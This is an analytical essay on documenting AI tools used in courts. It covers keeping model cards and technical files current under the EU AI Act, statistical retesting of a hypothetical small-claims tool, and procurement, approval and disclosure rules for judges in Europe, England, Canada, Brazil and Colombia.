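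Language models may make it more common for documentation to be complete but uninformative. *MetaGAI* and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) both study using language models to write the cards. This could save developers work they tend to skip, and a model that reads the code and test reports might describe them accurately. But if nobody has tested the summaries, a language model can still write a fluent paragraph about their quality, and readers would have more trouble noticing the missing tests than if the field were empty.

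A detailed card can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites Jiang and colleagues (2023), who found a significant gap between the performance that providers claim for their models and how the models perform when others use them. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as checking that documentation exists, from tests of how a system behaves. An assessor who confirms that the small-claims file has all nine parts has carried out a control, but would need to run the tool on new files to find out whether the 80% figure still holds for scans.

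No comparable figures exist for technical files, because providers show them only to authorities and do not yet have to write them for court tools. These files may turn out fuller than model cards, which are voluntary, because a provider risks a fine for leaving something out. But thousands of critical readers can see a model card on Hugging Face, while the provider of a court tool may be the only one who ever reads its technical file.

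## Keeping the documentation true as the system changes

Even if the provider of the small-claims tool documented version 1.0 fully and honestly, the documents describe the tool only as it was on the day of the test. The tool, the files it receives and the ways judges use it will all change, but the judge's page will still show an error rate of 5 in every 100 typed files until someone edits it.

To keep the documents true, the provider and the court administration have to repeat six steps: detect a change, assess it, retest the tool, revise the documents, notify the people who rely on them, and archive the old versions.

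### What makes a document go stale

| What changes | Example | What the documents get wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider trains the language model further on judges' feedback | The error rates |
| Underlying model | The supplier retires the language model and the provider moves to its successor | The error rates and the model card |
| Instructions | The provider tells the model to keep summaries under 200 words | The list of risks, because a short summary may omit more |
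| Data sources | The provider adds small-claims judgments to the database | The description of what the database holds |
| Mix of cases | The registry starts to accept photographs of documents | The overall 92%, and perhaps the rate for scans |
| Use | Judges start to prepare settlement hearings from the summaries | The intended purpose and the tests that support it |

The provider should know about changes it makes itself, but it may not know that a supplier has altered a model the provider rents over the internet, or that a registry has begun to accept photographs.

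A document can become out of date even when nobody changes the system it describes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hospital that links several AI systems. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. If the first provider recalibrates its system, the estimates may become more accurate while the alarms become less reliable, because the second provider tested its system on the old estimates. Similarly, a registry that buys better scanning software would change the text that the small-claims tool receives, and nobody could tell without a test whether the tool's suggestions would improve.

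Providers' tests can also put two versions into use at once. CERRE reports that providers often send some randomly chosen users to a new version to compare it with the old one. Two judges in the same court could then see different versions in the same week, and one page of documentation could not describe both.

### Evidence that documents fall behind

*AI Transparency Atlas* asserts in its introduction that major updates to models rarely lead to matching updates in their documentation, but the study did not test this. It found information about usage under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for software to compare two versions of a card. Its scoring scheme gives only 3 points out of 100 to a model's version and version history, so a badly outdated card could still score well.

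Developers can build one model from another by training it further or compressing it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which came from which. A derivative model's model card was about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

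A short card may still be current, because a developer can reasonably leave out what the parent's card already covers. A few very long cards may also have inflated the average difference. The longest card in the data has more than 18 million characters, while the median has about 2,000. But the derivative models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, with a shift towards English. If the small-claims provider moved to a derivative model, it could lose support for the court's language and find out only by reading the new model's entry closely.

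Copying the original model's card causes a different problem. According to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, the cards of derivative models often extend the card of the original. Test results copied this way look complete but were measured on the original model.

None of these studies measures staleness directly. To do that, researchers would have to compare when the models changed with when developers edited the cards.

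### Detecting a change

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, so the provider of a court tool largely decides what to log.

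A useful log for the small-claims tool would record, for each file, the date, the version of every component, whether the file was typed or scanned, the suggested precedents in order, and whether the judge opened them. A log that gave only "version 1.0" would not show an unannounced update to the language model. Judges may object to a record of what they opened, because it would show the court administration how each of them works. The log could leave out the judge's name, although in a small court people may still be able to tell who it was.

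Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider's plan for doing this is part of the technical file. The European Union's Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the duties begin for court tools. Many providers will probably have to write their plans before they see the template.

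The provider depends on courts for most of this data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system as the instructions for use describe and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If the only instruction is to "report errors", the provider will hear only of errors that judges notice, so a month without complaints is weak evidence that the system is accurate. Courts can get better evidence by periodically having judges check the suggestions against a random sample of files. They can send the provider the counts without the files.

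Article 73 separately requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a judge overlooks a defence because the summary left it out, that might qualify, but it might also look like an ordinary oversight, especially if nobody kept the summary.

### When a changed tool counts as a new one

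Once someone detects a change, the provider has to decide whether it is a "substantial modification". If it is, the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 43(4) requires this even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

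The definition covers a change that affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* covers one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding. If "may affect" is enough, almost any replacement of a language model would count. Under the definition, a provider could test the new model, conclude that the tool still complies, and treat the replacement as routine.

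Applied to the small-claims tool, the rules give roughly these answers.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The tool starts to predict who will win | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| A new language model makes the tool less accurate, and the assessment did not foresee it | Probably |
| A new language model keeps within limits that the assessment set | Probably not |
| The provider adds judgments every month, as it planned before release | No |
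| The administration adjusts how the tool ranks precedents, using a setting the provider supplies | Unsettled |
| The registry receives more scans | Probably not, because nobody has changed the tool |

More scans could raise the error rate by more than a new model would, and the law would still not require a new assessment, so monitoring has to catch the increase. An adjusted setting matters because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. CERRE notes in a similar example about hiring software that the risks can shift without any change to the code or training data. Before changing a setting, an administration should therefore ask whether the provider's assessment covered the new value.

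A new assessment can reuse some earlier test results. CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. With software, it is hard to know which aspects those are. The small-claims provider could keep its test results for the program that reads scans, because that program does not depend on the language model. The summaries, the order of the precedents, the stated reasons and the tool's resistance to hidden text all depend on the model, so a new model could change any of them.

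Because court tools go through internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial, and an authority that disagrees may not say so until much later. Clearer criteria would help. CERRE proposes lists of changes that do and do not qualify, like those medical device regulators already use, and suggests learning from draft guidance on software updates under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. As of June 2026, the Commission had not published its guidelines on substantial modification.

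CERRE observes that general-purpose assistants have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for measuring changes. A court that lets judges use such an assistant can make its own baseline by keeping a fixed set of past files with answers that judges have agreed on, and running the assistant on them after each update.

Whether a change is substantial also helps to decide if the AI Act applies before 2030 to a tool in service before 2 December 2027. The European Union's Omnibus refers to "significant changes" in a system's design, which recital 177 of the Act equates in substance with substantial modifications. Such a tool has usually had no conformity assessment, so its provider can hardly argue that it planned the change in one. The deadline also gives providers a reason to replace a model in November 2027 instead of January 2028, or to keep an outdated one running for years,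 to put off the new duties.

### Changes fixed in advance

Some systems keep learning after release by adapting automatically to what their users do. Under the European Commission's recital, such changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Article 43(4) also requires them to appear in the technical file. The definition of substantial modification excludes other changes that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, so a provider could plan for a new model as well.

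The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. CERRE describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A sentence such as "we may replace any component with a better one" would cover nearly everything without giving a court any useful information. A plan that named one successor model would be useless if the supplier released a different one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed approach called a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application for each. The plan has three parts, which the small-claims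 provider could adopt.

| Part of an FDA plan | What it might contain for the small-claims tool |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Replace the language model with a newer one from the same supplier, at most once a year. No new tasks, types of case or languages. |
| Modification protocol | Run the new version on the original 1,000 files. Release it only if at least 910 first suggestions are right, including at least 155 of the 200 for scans. Otherwise keep the old version. |
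| Impact assessment | A new model may write smoother summaries that omit more. Before release, judges compare 100 summaries with their files. |

The protocol is the most useful part because it sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results. A provider that sets the mark afterwards can always choose one that the new version meets. In its guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to tell users that a device has such a plan and to update the labelling as the device changes.

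The main difference from the EU's internal control is that someone outside the company reviews an FDA plan before the product reaches users. The comparison has limits because the FDA has specialist reviewers and a long history of approving devices, while the authorities that will supervise court tools are new to the work. But a court administration can do part of the FDA's job by asking to see the plan before signing a contract and rejecting any plan without numbers.

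### What a check of 200 files can show

Suppose the supplier retires the language model behind version 1.0, and the small-claims provider builds version 1.1 on the successor model without any such plan. The administration tests version 1.1 on 200 recent files before judges start using it. Judges apply the same standard as in the original test and find the first suggestion right in 176 files (88%), compared with 92% of 1,000 files for version 1.0.

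The gap of 4 percentage points might be a real decline, or the 200 files might happen to be harder than usual. Statisticians compare such a gap with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample through chance alone. For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ files, it is

standard error = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

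Here the standard error of the gap is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors. By convention, researchers want about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten.

| Files checked with version 1.1 | Right | Gap from version 1.0, in standard errors |
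|---|---|---|
| 200 | 176 (88%) | 1.6 |
| 400 | 352 (88%) | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 3.0 |

The same 88% would be strong evidence of a decline if it came from 1,000 files, but from 200 files it proves neither a decline nor that the new version is as good as the old. The results are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fall of almost 9 percentage points. If the true rate had dropped to 88%, a check of 200 files would show a decline of less than 2 standard errors about six times in ten. A provider that announced "testing found no significant decline" would be accurate but would mislead most judges.

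A larger share of scans could also explain the gap, but suppose that this sample has the same proportions as the original test.

| Type of file | Version 1.0, wrong | Version 1.1, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 40 of 800 (5%) | 9 of 160 (6%) |
| Scanned | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| All | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Nearly all of the extra errors are in scans, where the gap is 2.1 standard errors. Forty files is a small sample, and anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find a bad group by chance. But the administration knew scans were the weak point before it ran the check, so it had good reason to look at them separately. It would learn more from checking another 160 scans than another 160 files of all kinds.

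The provider can also run version 1.1 on the original 1,000 files, and judges would need to look again only at those where the first suggestion had changed. Suppose 70 right suggestions became wrong and 30 wrong ones became right. The total would again be 880, a net loss of 40. With 100 such switches, chance alone would typically produce a net change of only about 10 (the square root of 100), so the loss is 4 standard errors. This is stronger evidence than 1,000 new files would give, for much less work. The check on recent files is still needed, because the old files cannot show how the tool handles the cases that reach the court now, and the new model's training data may include their published judgments.

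### Rewriting the documents

After the retest, the provider has to correct the same figures in the technical file, the instructions for use and the public database, and the administration has to correct the judge's page. The simplest way to avoid contradictions is to store each figure once, with its version and date, and have every document draw on that record. A small company will be tempted to let a language model rewrite the documents.

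*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* introduces MCGenie, a system that writes a model card from the files that developers publish alongside a model. The researchers tried it on 48 popular models and had other language models check the cards against those files. The checkers found no errors in 26 cards. In each of the other 22, they flagged errors in one to three of the 34 sections, which amounted to fewer than 2% of all sections across the 48 cards. The researchers did not verify the flagged errors by hand, and the checkers may have missed others.

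In about 60% of the errors, the card did not match the source it cited, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were claims that the sources did not support. One mismatch came from an outdated source. According to the card for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, which cited the research paper, the model divides sound into 80 frequency bands. The model's configuration file gives 128. MCGenie had copied the paper's figure correctly, but the paper described earlier versions of the model.

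This weakness is likely to matter more for updates than for new cards. Papers influenced MCGenie's output more than any other source, and configuration files had hardly any effect. But when a developer updates a model, the configuration may change while the paper stays the same. Courts also need the sections on caveats and performance measures, but MCGenie left the caveats empty in 12 of the 48 cards, compared with 3 of the human-written ones, and the performance measures empty in 15, compared with 7.

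*MetaGAI* found similar gaps in a larger test. The most complete of ten language models left out 21% of the fields filled in the reference model cards. The models did worst on subjects such as maintenance and ethical considerations, where on average they covered less than half of the expected content. Giving the best model more source documents hardly helped. The researchers recommend treating the cards as drafts for people to check. Newer models would probably do better.

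Templates go out of date as well. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, issued a "zero draft", an early text for a standards body to develop, with templates for documenting datasets and models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) proposes keeping these templates current by comparing their words with those in 1.58 million Hugging Face model cards. Words that are common in the cards but rare in the templates would suggest topics to add. Another 753,881 models had no card.

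The results show how hard this is to automate. The two most frequent words in the cards were "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's standard form marks empty fields with "More Information Needed". If so, the method was partly counting empty fields. Bajcsy and Keyrouz also list template words that supposedly never occur in the cards. The list includes "reliability", but also "available" and "number", so a processing error seems more likely than a million developers never using those words. Bajcsy and Keyrouz conclude that people still have to decide on each revision. For courts, a more basic objection is that the method treats what developers commonly write as best practice, so it would not add topics they commonly leave out.

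### Telling the judges

If the administration releases version 1.1 after its check, judges need to know before they next open the tool. The notice could read as follows.

> On 1 March, the small-claims tool moves to version 1.1, which uses a new language model. **If the file is a scan, we recommend searching for precedents yourself before you look at the tool's suggestions.** We tried the new version on 40 scans, and its first suggestion was irrelevant in 15. We would have expected about 8 with the old version. For typed files, the tool seems to work about as well as before, with an irrelevant first suggestion in 9 of 160. Nobody has measured errors in the summaries in either version, so we recommend reading the file before you rely on one. Summaries made before 1 March come from the old version, and the version number is at the foot of each summary. We are checking another 160 scans and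 will write again by 1 April. We ask that you report errors to the AI desk. You may leave the tool off in any case.

Like the judge's page, the notice leaves out the overall figure. It also gives no standard errors, but its counts show judges that the warning is based on a small sample. It tells judges what to do about scans before a decline is proven, because an unnecessary search takes a few minutes, while an irrelevant precedent could affect the judgment. It also commits the administration to a date so that a temporary warning does not stay in place for years.

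Nobody seems to have tested notices like this on judges. Unlike the *Loomis* cautions, which did not help lay people identify who would reoffend, this one at least shows which files need more care. Before sending it to everyone, the administration could test it on ten judges by asking them a question about a scanned defence, as the British medicines regulator does with leaflets.

Notices lose their effect if there are too many. The monthly additions to the database do not change what a judge should do, so they belong in a list of changes that judges can consult. A new model, a new error rate or a newly discovered fault should prompt a message, and the administration should correct the judge's page on the same day. Otherwise a judge who returns to the page in April will read that 20 of every 100 scans go wrong and may reasonably conclude that the problem is over.

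### Keeping the old versions

Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep the technical file and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system reaches the market or enters service. The provider must also keep the file up to date. Overwriting the old text could satisfy this second duty, but it would leave no description of the tool a judge used three years ago. The provider should therefore save each version of the file unchanged, with the dates when the system it describes was running. The Act does not cover the judge's page or the change notices, so the administration has to archive those itself.

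Logs can disappear much sooner. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a respondent discovered after eight months that the court had overlooked a scanned letter, the technical file would still show how version 1.1 handled scans in general. But if the administration had deleted the logs after six months, it might be impossible to establish which version summarised the case or whether the tool had read the letter.

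Six months is only a minimum, and a court could keep the logs until the time for appealing or reopening a case has passed. Data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, but a log doesn't need to contain the file itself. If the court also kept the summary with the case, it could answer the respondent's question from the case number, the version of each component, the type of file, a list of the documents the tool managed to read, and the suggestions the tool made.

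## How courts use the documents to run their own tools

An archive lets a court answer questions about old cases. Most of the other documents are useful earlier, when someone in the court is about to make a decision about the tool. For the invented small-claims tool, those decisions would come at seven stages.

| Stage | What the court has to decide | Documents that help |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Whether it needs generative AI, and on what terms | A statement of the need, the instructions for use, the contract |
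| Pilot | Whether the tool improves on present practice | The provider's test results and the court's own counts |
| Approval | Which uses to allow | A risk assessment and a list of permitted uses |
| Training | What judges should know before they start | The judge's page and examples of wrong outputs |
| Daily use | Whether to accept an output | The judge's page and the cited passages |
| Incident | What went wrong, and in whose cases | Logs and old versions of the documents |
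| Withdrawal | Whether to stop, and what to go back to | Monitoring results and a plan for returning to the old system |

### Buying the tool

Under the guidelines on generative AI that CEPEJ adopted in December 2025, a court should identify its problem before looking at any product, then compare conventional and novel solutions and choose the most suitable and least risky one. It should use generative AI only where the alternatives are ineffective or inefficient. If judges in small claims lose time because the search engine cannot find a judgment about a "lessor" when they type "landlord", a list of synonyms might be enough. If the court writes down what it needs, it can also check a year later whether the tool meets that need.

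CEPEJ regards general-purpose products as only a first step and prefers tools that developers have adapted to judicial work and that run under public control. When a court does buy a commercial tool, CEPEJ wants a formal contract that forbids the supplier to retrain models on judicial data without express authorisation, requires it to destroy data after a fixed period, settles who is liable for failures, and covers security audits and incident response. The list has no clause on error rates for different types of file, or on notice when the supplier changes the model. Courts should add both, because a court that copied only the list into its contract would protect litigants' data but might never learn that the tool makes errors four times as often on scans.

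The contract matters most for the simplest tools. CEPEJ advises courts to start with administrative tasks such as extracting names and dates, allocating cases, answering questions about procedure and transcribing hearings afterwards. In its draft examples, the European Commission puts case assignment, court chatbots and transcription outside the high-risk class and exempts the extraction of names and roles. A court that follows CEPEJ's cautious advice therefore starts with tools for which the AI Act gives it no right to instructions for use.

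### Trying it out

CEPEJ proposes that courts introduce generative AI in phases and move on only after evaluating the last one.

| Phase | Typical uses | What the court does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None yet | Audits its readiness, trains staff, sets up oversight committees |
| Administration | Data extraction, chatbots, transcription | Measures workload, user satisfaction and time to adapt |
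| Drafting and analysis | Hearing minutes, routine orders, formal checks on appeals | Compares work with and without the tool, looks for bias, studies patterns of use |
| Advice on cases | Summaries, suggested case law, draft decisions in standardised procedures | Requires a positive evaluation, separate approval of each step and a protocol for going back |

The small-claims tool belongs in the last row, so it should not be a court's first purchase. CEPEJ would pilot tools in procedures such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents. It limits generative AI to technical support in matters involving minors or loss of liberty.

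None of the measures in the table counts the errors that judges let through, although CEPEJ asks elsewhere for a rigorous evaluation of accuracy before courts move to sensitive functions. It is hard to tell from a pilot whether a tool increases such errors. Suppose judges decide 300 small claims with the tool, taking 32 minutes per case, and 300 without it, taking 40. Other judges then read all 600 files and find that the first group overlooked a defence in 12 cases and the second in 6. The time saving is obvious, but the difference in overlooked defences is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the court would need more than 1,100 files in each group.

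A court can get better evidence about omitted defences, with less work, by having judges compare 100 summaries directly with the case files, because summaries probably omit defences more often than judges overlook them. It should also decide before the pilot what rate of omissions would make it stop. A busy court will be tempted to report the eight minutes and call the other results inconclusive.

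CEPEJ wants courts to be able to return to their previous systems if generative AI does not objectively improve the service, and to change suppliers without losing functions. Keeping both options open costs money. If the administration cancels its legal database subscription to pay for the AI tool, it can no longer return to its previous system, even if its protocol provides for doing so.

### Approving it

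England and Wales has centralised approval of judicial AI tools. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, sets out what the judiciary expects of any AI tool that judges use or that others use on their behalf. According to the legal news site Legal Cheek, the lead judge for AI considers new products and pilots through one steering group, the only route for overseeing their development, piloting and deployment. Concerns go to the same group. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) that the pilots range from summarising documents to transcription.

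A single group can read a provider's documents once on behalf of every court, and it has more bargaining power than one courthouse when a provider refuses to give figures for scanned pages. But it can also delay approval. If approval takes a year, some judges will meanwhile use public chatbots that the group has no documents for.

The statement also makes the individual judge responsible for every AI output used in judicial work. The judge must review, verify and approve each one, and AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning. A judge therefore cannot rely on the steering group's approval as a reason to trust a particular summary.

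Canada relies more on classifying uses of AI. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) describes three categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Editorial help, chronologies of undisputed facts, summaries that the judge then verifies |
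| High-risk, only with independent verification | Finding inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, translating preliminary reasons |
| Prohibited | Putting court documents into tools outside the court's control, assessing credibility, deciding questions of fact or law |

The Canadian "high-risk" category limits what a judge may do, while the AI Act's high-risk class mainly imposes duties on the companies and administrations behind a tool. In Canada, the small-claims tool's summaries would be permitted if the judge verified them, which is a clearer rule than a European judge would have. In the EU, the summaries would come with a technical file, which would eventually give the judge better information than a Canadian judge would have.

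Quebec's courts issued stricter guidelines in September, some months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a decision had cited non-existent case law. The courts acknowledge that judges have no approved, secure generative AI tool, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*. Judges may use AI to revise or translate text they have written, but should not give it draft judgments or notes on pending cases. These rules are hard to reconcile, because most of the text a judge might want to revise is a draft judgment. An approved tool with a contract would remove much of the difficulty.

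An approving body could not apply CEPEJ's standard for explanation literally. CEPEJ wants courts to use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. No large language model meets that condition, yet the same guidelines recommend language models for summaries and drafts. CEPEJ also asks for systems that can indicate the source of each statement they generate, which is practicable and lets a judge check the text. A court could reasonably require sources for generated text and interpretable models for scores, though CEPEJ does not propose this compromise.

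### What Brazil and Colombia put on record

In Brazil, courts approve their own tools within a national system of records. Under *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) of the CNJ, the council that oversees the judiciary, each court rates the risk of a tool it develops or buys. A national committee can change the rating or order an assessment of the tool's impact. Courts register their projects on Sinapses, a platform for storing, testing and auditing models. They must also publish plain-language reports on their use of AI.

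Two of the Brazilian rules go further than the AI Act. Courts must check a tool's compatibility with fundamental rights at every phase, including updates and retraining, whereas the Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. If there are signs that a tool has violated fundamental rights, the bar association and the public prosecutor's office can see the impact assessments and ask the committee to consider an audit. Both bodies have the skill to use the documents and no stake in defending the tool. The resolution also bans tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision, which would rule out the use Wisconsin allowed in *Loomis*. The resolution is weaker on explanation, because it defines explainability as a clear understanding of how AI reaches its results "whenever technically possible".

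Colombia's rules on judges' use of AI began with a labour court judge who used ChatGPT in a ruling on a claim to protect constitutional rights. The Corte Constitucional (2024) reviewed the case in judgment T-323. It held that judges who use AI must not let it replace human reasoning and owe duties of transparency, responsibility and privacy, and that careless use could make them liable. It also ordered the council that administers the courts to circulate the judgment to every judicial office in the country, which the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) did with a plain-language guide in question-and-answer form. In December the council issued guidelines for the whole judicial branch, the Superior Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement No. PCSJA24-12243* (2024). They note that a specialised or institutional knowledge base, together with human control, could overcome some of the weaknesses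 of general tools.

In Brazil the main records describe the AI tool, so a litigant could learn that the court has one without learning whether the judge used it. In Colombia the constitutional duty of transparency falls on the judge, so a litigant should have a better chance of learning that the judge used a tool. But if that tool was ChatGPT, the litigant may have no test results to request for that kind of case.

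### The duties of an EU court

In the EU, courts will have to follow the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that they use them according to the instructions. If the provider of the small-claims tool writes that judges must also read the whole file, a court that schedules too many hearings for judges to do this may be in breach. Providers have an incentive to include such a requirement because it shifts responsibility for an overlooked defence to the court. An administration should therefore read the oversight measures before signing and ask whether its judges have time to carry them out.

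Article 14 requires the provider to identify human oversight measures and either build them into the system or leave them to the deployer. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in the experiment on the *Loomis* warnings knew about the machine's limits but became no better at spotting its errors.

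Article 26 adds that overseers need competence, training, authority and support. In a court, no single person is likely to have authority over both the system and the judgments, so the administration has to appoint someone to oversee the system and rely on judges to oversee its use in each case. The administration must also refuse to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, which it can quickly check before signing. Where it controls the input, it must ensure that the input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. For example, it can choose a scanner that captures faint pencil, even though it cannot control how respondents write.

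Article 4, on AI literacy, covers every AI system, including transcription software and office assistants. As amended by the European Union in July 2026, it requires providers and deployers to take measures that support the AI literacy of their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. These measures must take into account what those people already know and whom the system affects, but the article does not require any individual to reach a specific level. A court could claim to have taken a measure by e-mailing its judges a leaflet, so Article 26, which is worded more strictly, matters more for high-risk tools.

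### Whether judges must tell the parties

CEPEJ holds that courts should document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and that parties have a right to know which elements of a decision it assisted. The Canadian Judicial Council takes nearly the opposite view on disclosure by individual judges. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that judges will not typically need to disclose their use of AI, just as they need not disclose their use of law clerks, translation software or a spelling checker. The Council places the duty of transparency on courts as institutions, which should be ready to explain how they evaluated, approved and secured their tools. In Brazil, the lawyer Menna Barreto (2026) argues in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?* that judges need not disclose AI use in a decision, although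 the resolution requires clear information for external users.

The case against requiring judges to disclose AI use is that they already sign their reasons and answer for them. A losing party can attack those reasons on appeal whether they began with a clerk's memo, a textbook or a chatbot. Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He said he took full personal responsibility for the text and had known the answer well enough to recognise an acceptable one. A duty to disclose would also need a limit, because search engines and word processors now contain AI. If it covered all such tools, every judgment would carry the same notice and readers would ignore it. A narrower duty could lead to appeals about what counted as AI use rather than whether the decision was right.

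The case for disclosure is that the parties can see errors that the judge cannot. A judge who relies on a summary cannot tell that it left out the respondent's letter, but the respondent would notice. Comparing the tools with clerks also understates the risk, because a clerk's slip affects one file, while a tool that cannot read letters with typed stamps fails on every such letter. Nobody can connect those cases without knowing that the tool was used in each. Courts are also stricter with litigants than with themselves. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any submission that contains AI-generated content, according to Mondaq's *Using AI In The Courtroom And Emerging Issues*.

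In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African case decided in August 2026, a bank wanted to repossess a car, and the customer argued that it had not credited his manual payments. ITWeb, a technology news site, reports that the judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the customer's payment records with the bank's ledger, checked the result, found that the bank had credited the payments, and disclosed all this in the judgment. The reconciliation was central to the dispute. Because the judge disclosed it, the customer could check the figures for mistakes, but only after he had lost. Disclosure before the judgment would have let him object in time. The technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck told ITWeb that judges should also keep a record of what they gave the system, its output, the model and the checks they made.

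England's Civil Justice Council drew a similar distinction for lawyers in its final report on AI in court documents. It rejected a general duty to declare AI use but recommended a declaration by expert witnesses, because the other side must be able to test their evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. Applied to judges, that reasoning would require disclosure when an output supplies a fact or an assessment that the parties have not seen, such as a reconciliation, a risk score or a summary the judge relied on, but not when a tool only corrects grammar. This seems the best place to draw the line, because it depends on what a party could do with the information.

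The AI Act will settle part of the dispute in the EU. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems in areas such as justice must inform people when a system makes or assists in decisions about them. The duty falls on the administration, covers individuals but not companies, and does not specify how much people must be told. If the small-claims tool runs on every file by default, one passage in the court's first letter would be enough: "A computer program summarises the papers in your case for the judge, who also reads them. You may ask for a copy of the summary." The article does not require the court to offer a copy, but having one would help a respondent notice a missing letter.

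The rule would not cover a judge who uses a general assistant for a task outside the high-risk class. For those uses, a policy could adapt Law360 Canada's proposal for litigants, which is to require disclosure and promise not to hold it against the person who discloses. The equivalent for judges would be a rule that AI use alone is not a ground of appeal. Otherwise, judges who disclose their AI use would face more challenges than those who don't.

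### Who reads the documents when caseloads are heavy

The pressure to use AI comes largely from backlogs. Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts in England and Wales recommends AI summaries of the initial details of the prosecution case for staff doing preliminary reviews, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026) reports that Leveson also suggested courts could rely on summaries of witness statements in case management decisions. The Law Society replied that AI is no substitute for investment in buildings and staff.

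The judges who most need an AI tool's help have the least time to check its output, and checking can take more time than the tool saves. Suppose a small-claims judge needs 20 minutes to find a precedent by hand but five to read a suggested one, and 15 minutes to read a file but two to read its summary.

| Task | By hand | With the tool, fully checked | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a precedent, typed file | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
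| Find a precedent, scanned file | 20 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Learn what the file contains | 15 minutes | 17 minutes | −2 minutes |

The times for precedents include a search by hand in the 5% or 20% of files where the suggestion is irrelevant. The summary saves no time, because a judge must read the file to be sure that nothing is missing, although seeing the summary first may make that reading faster. The English rule that judges verify every output therefore removes most of the time saving that makes summaries attractive, unless judges quietly stop verifying. Leveson's suggestion is safer than it would be for a final judgment, since a later hearing can correct a poor timetable, but the rule as Legal Cheek reports it has no exception for case management.

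Guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests that AI may help to summarise large bodies of text but warns against using it for legal research, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. The warning makes sense for public chatbots that invent cases. ITWeb describes a South African case in which a judge tested ChatGPT on a false citation and it confirmed that the case existed. But a tool that can suggest only judgments from a court's own database gives the judge actual judgments to read, which a summary does not.

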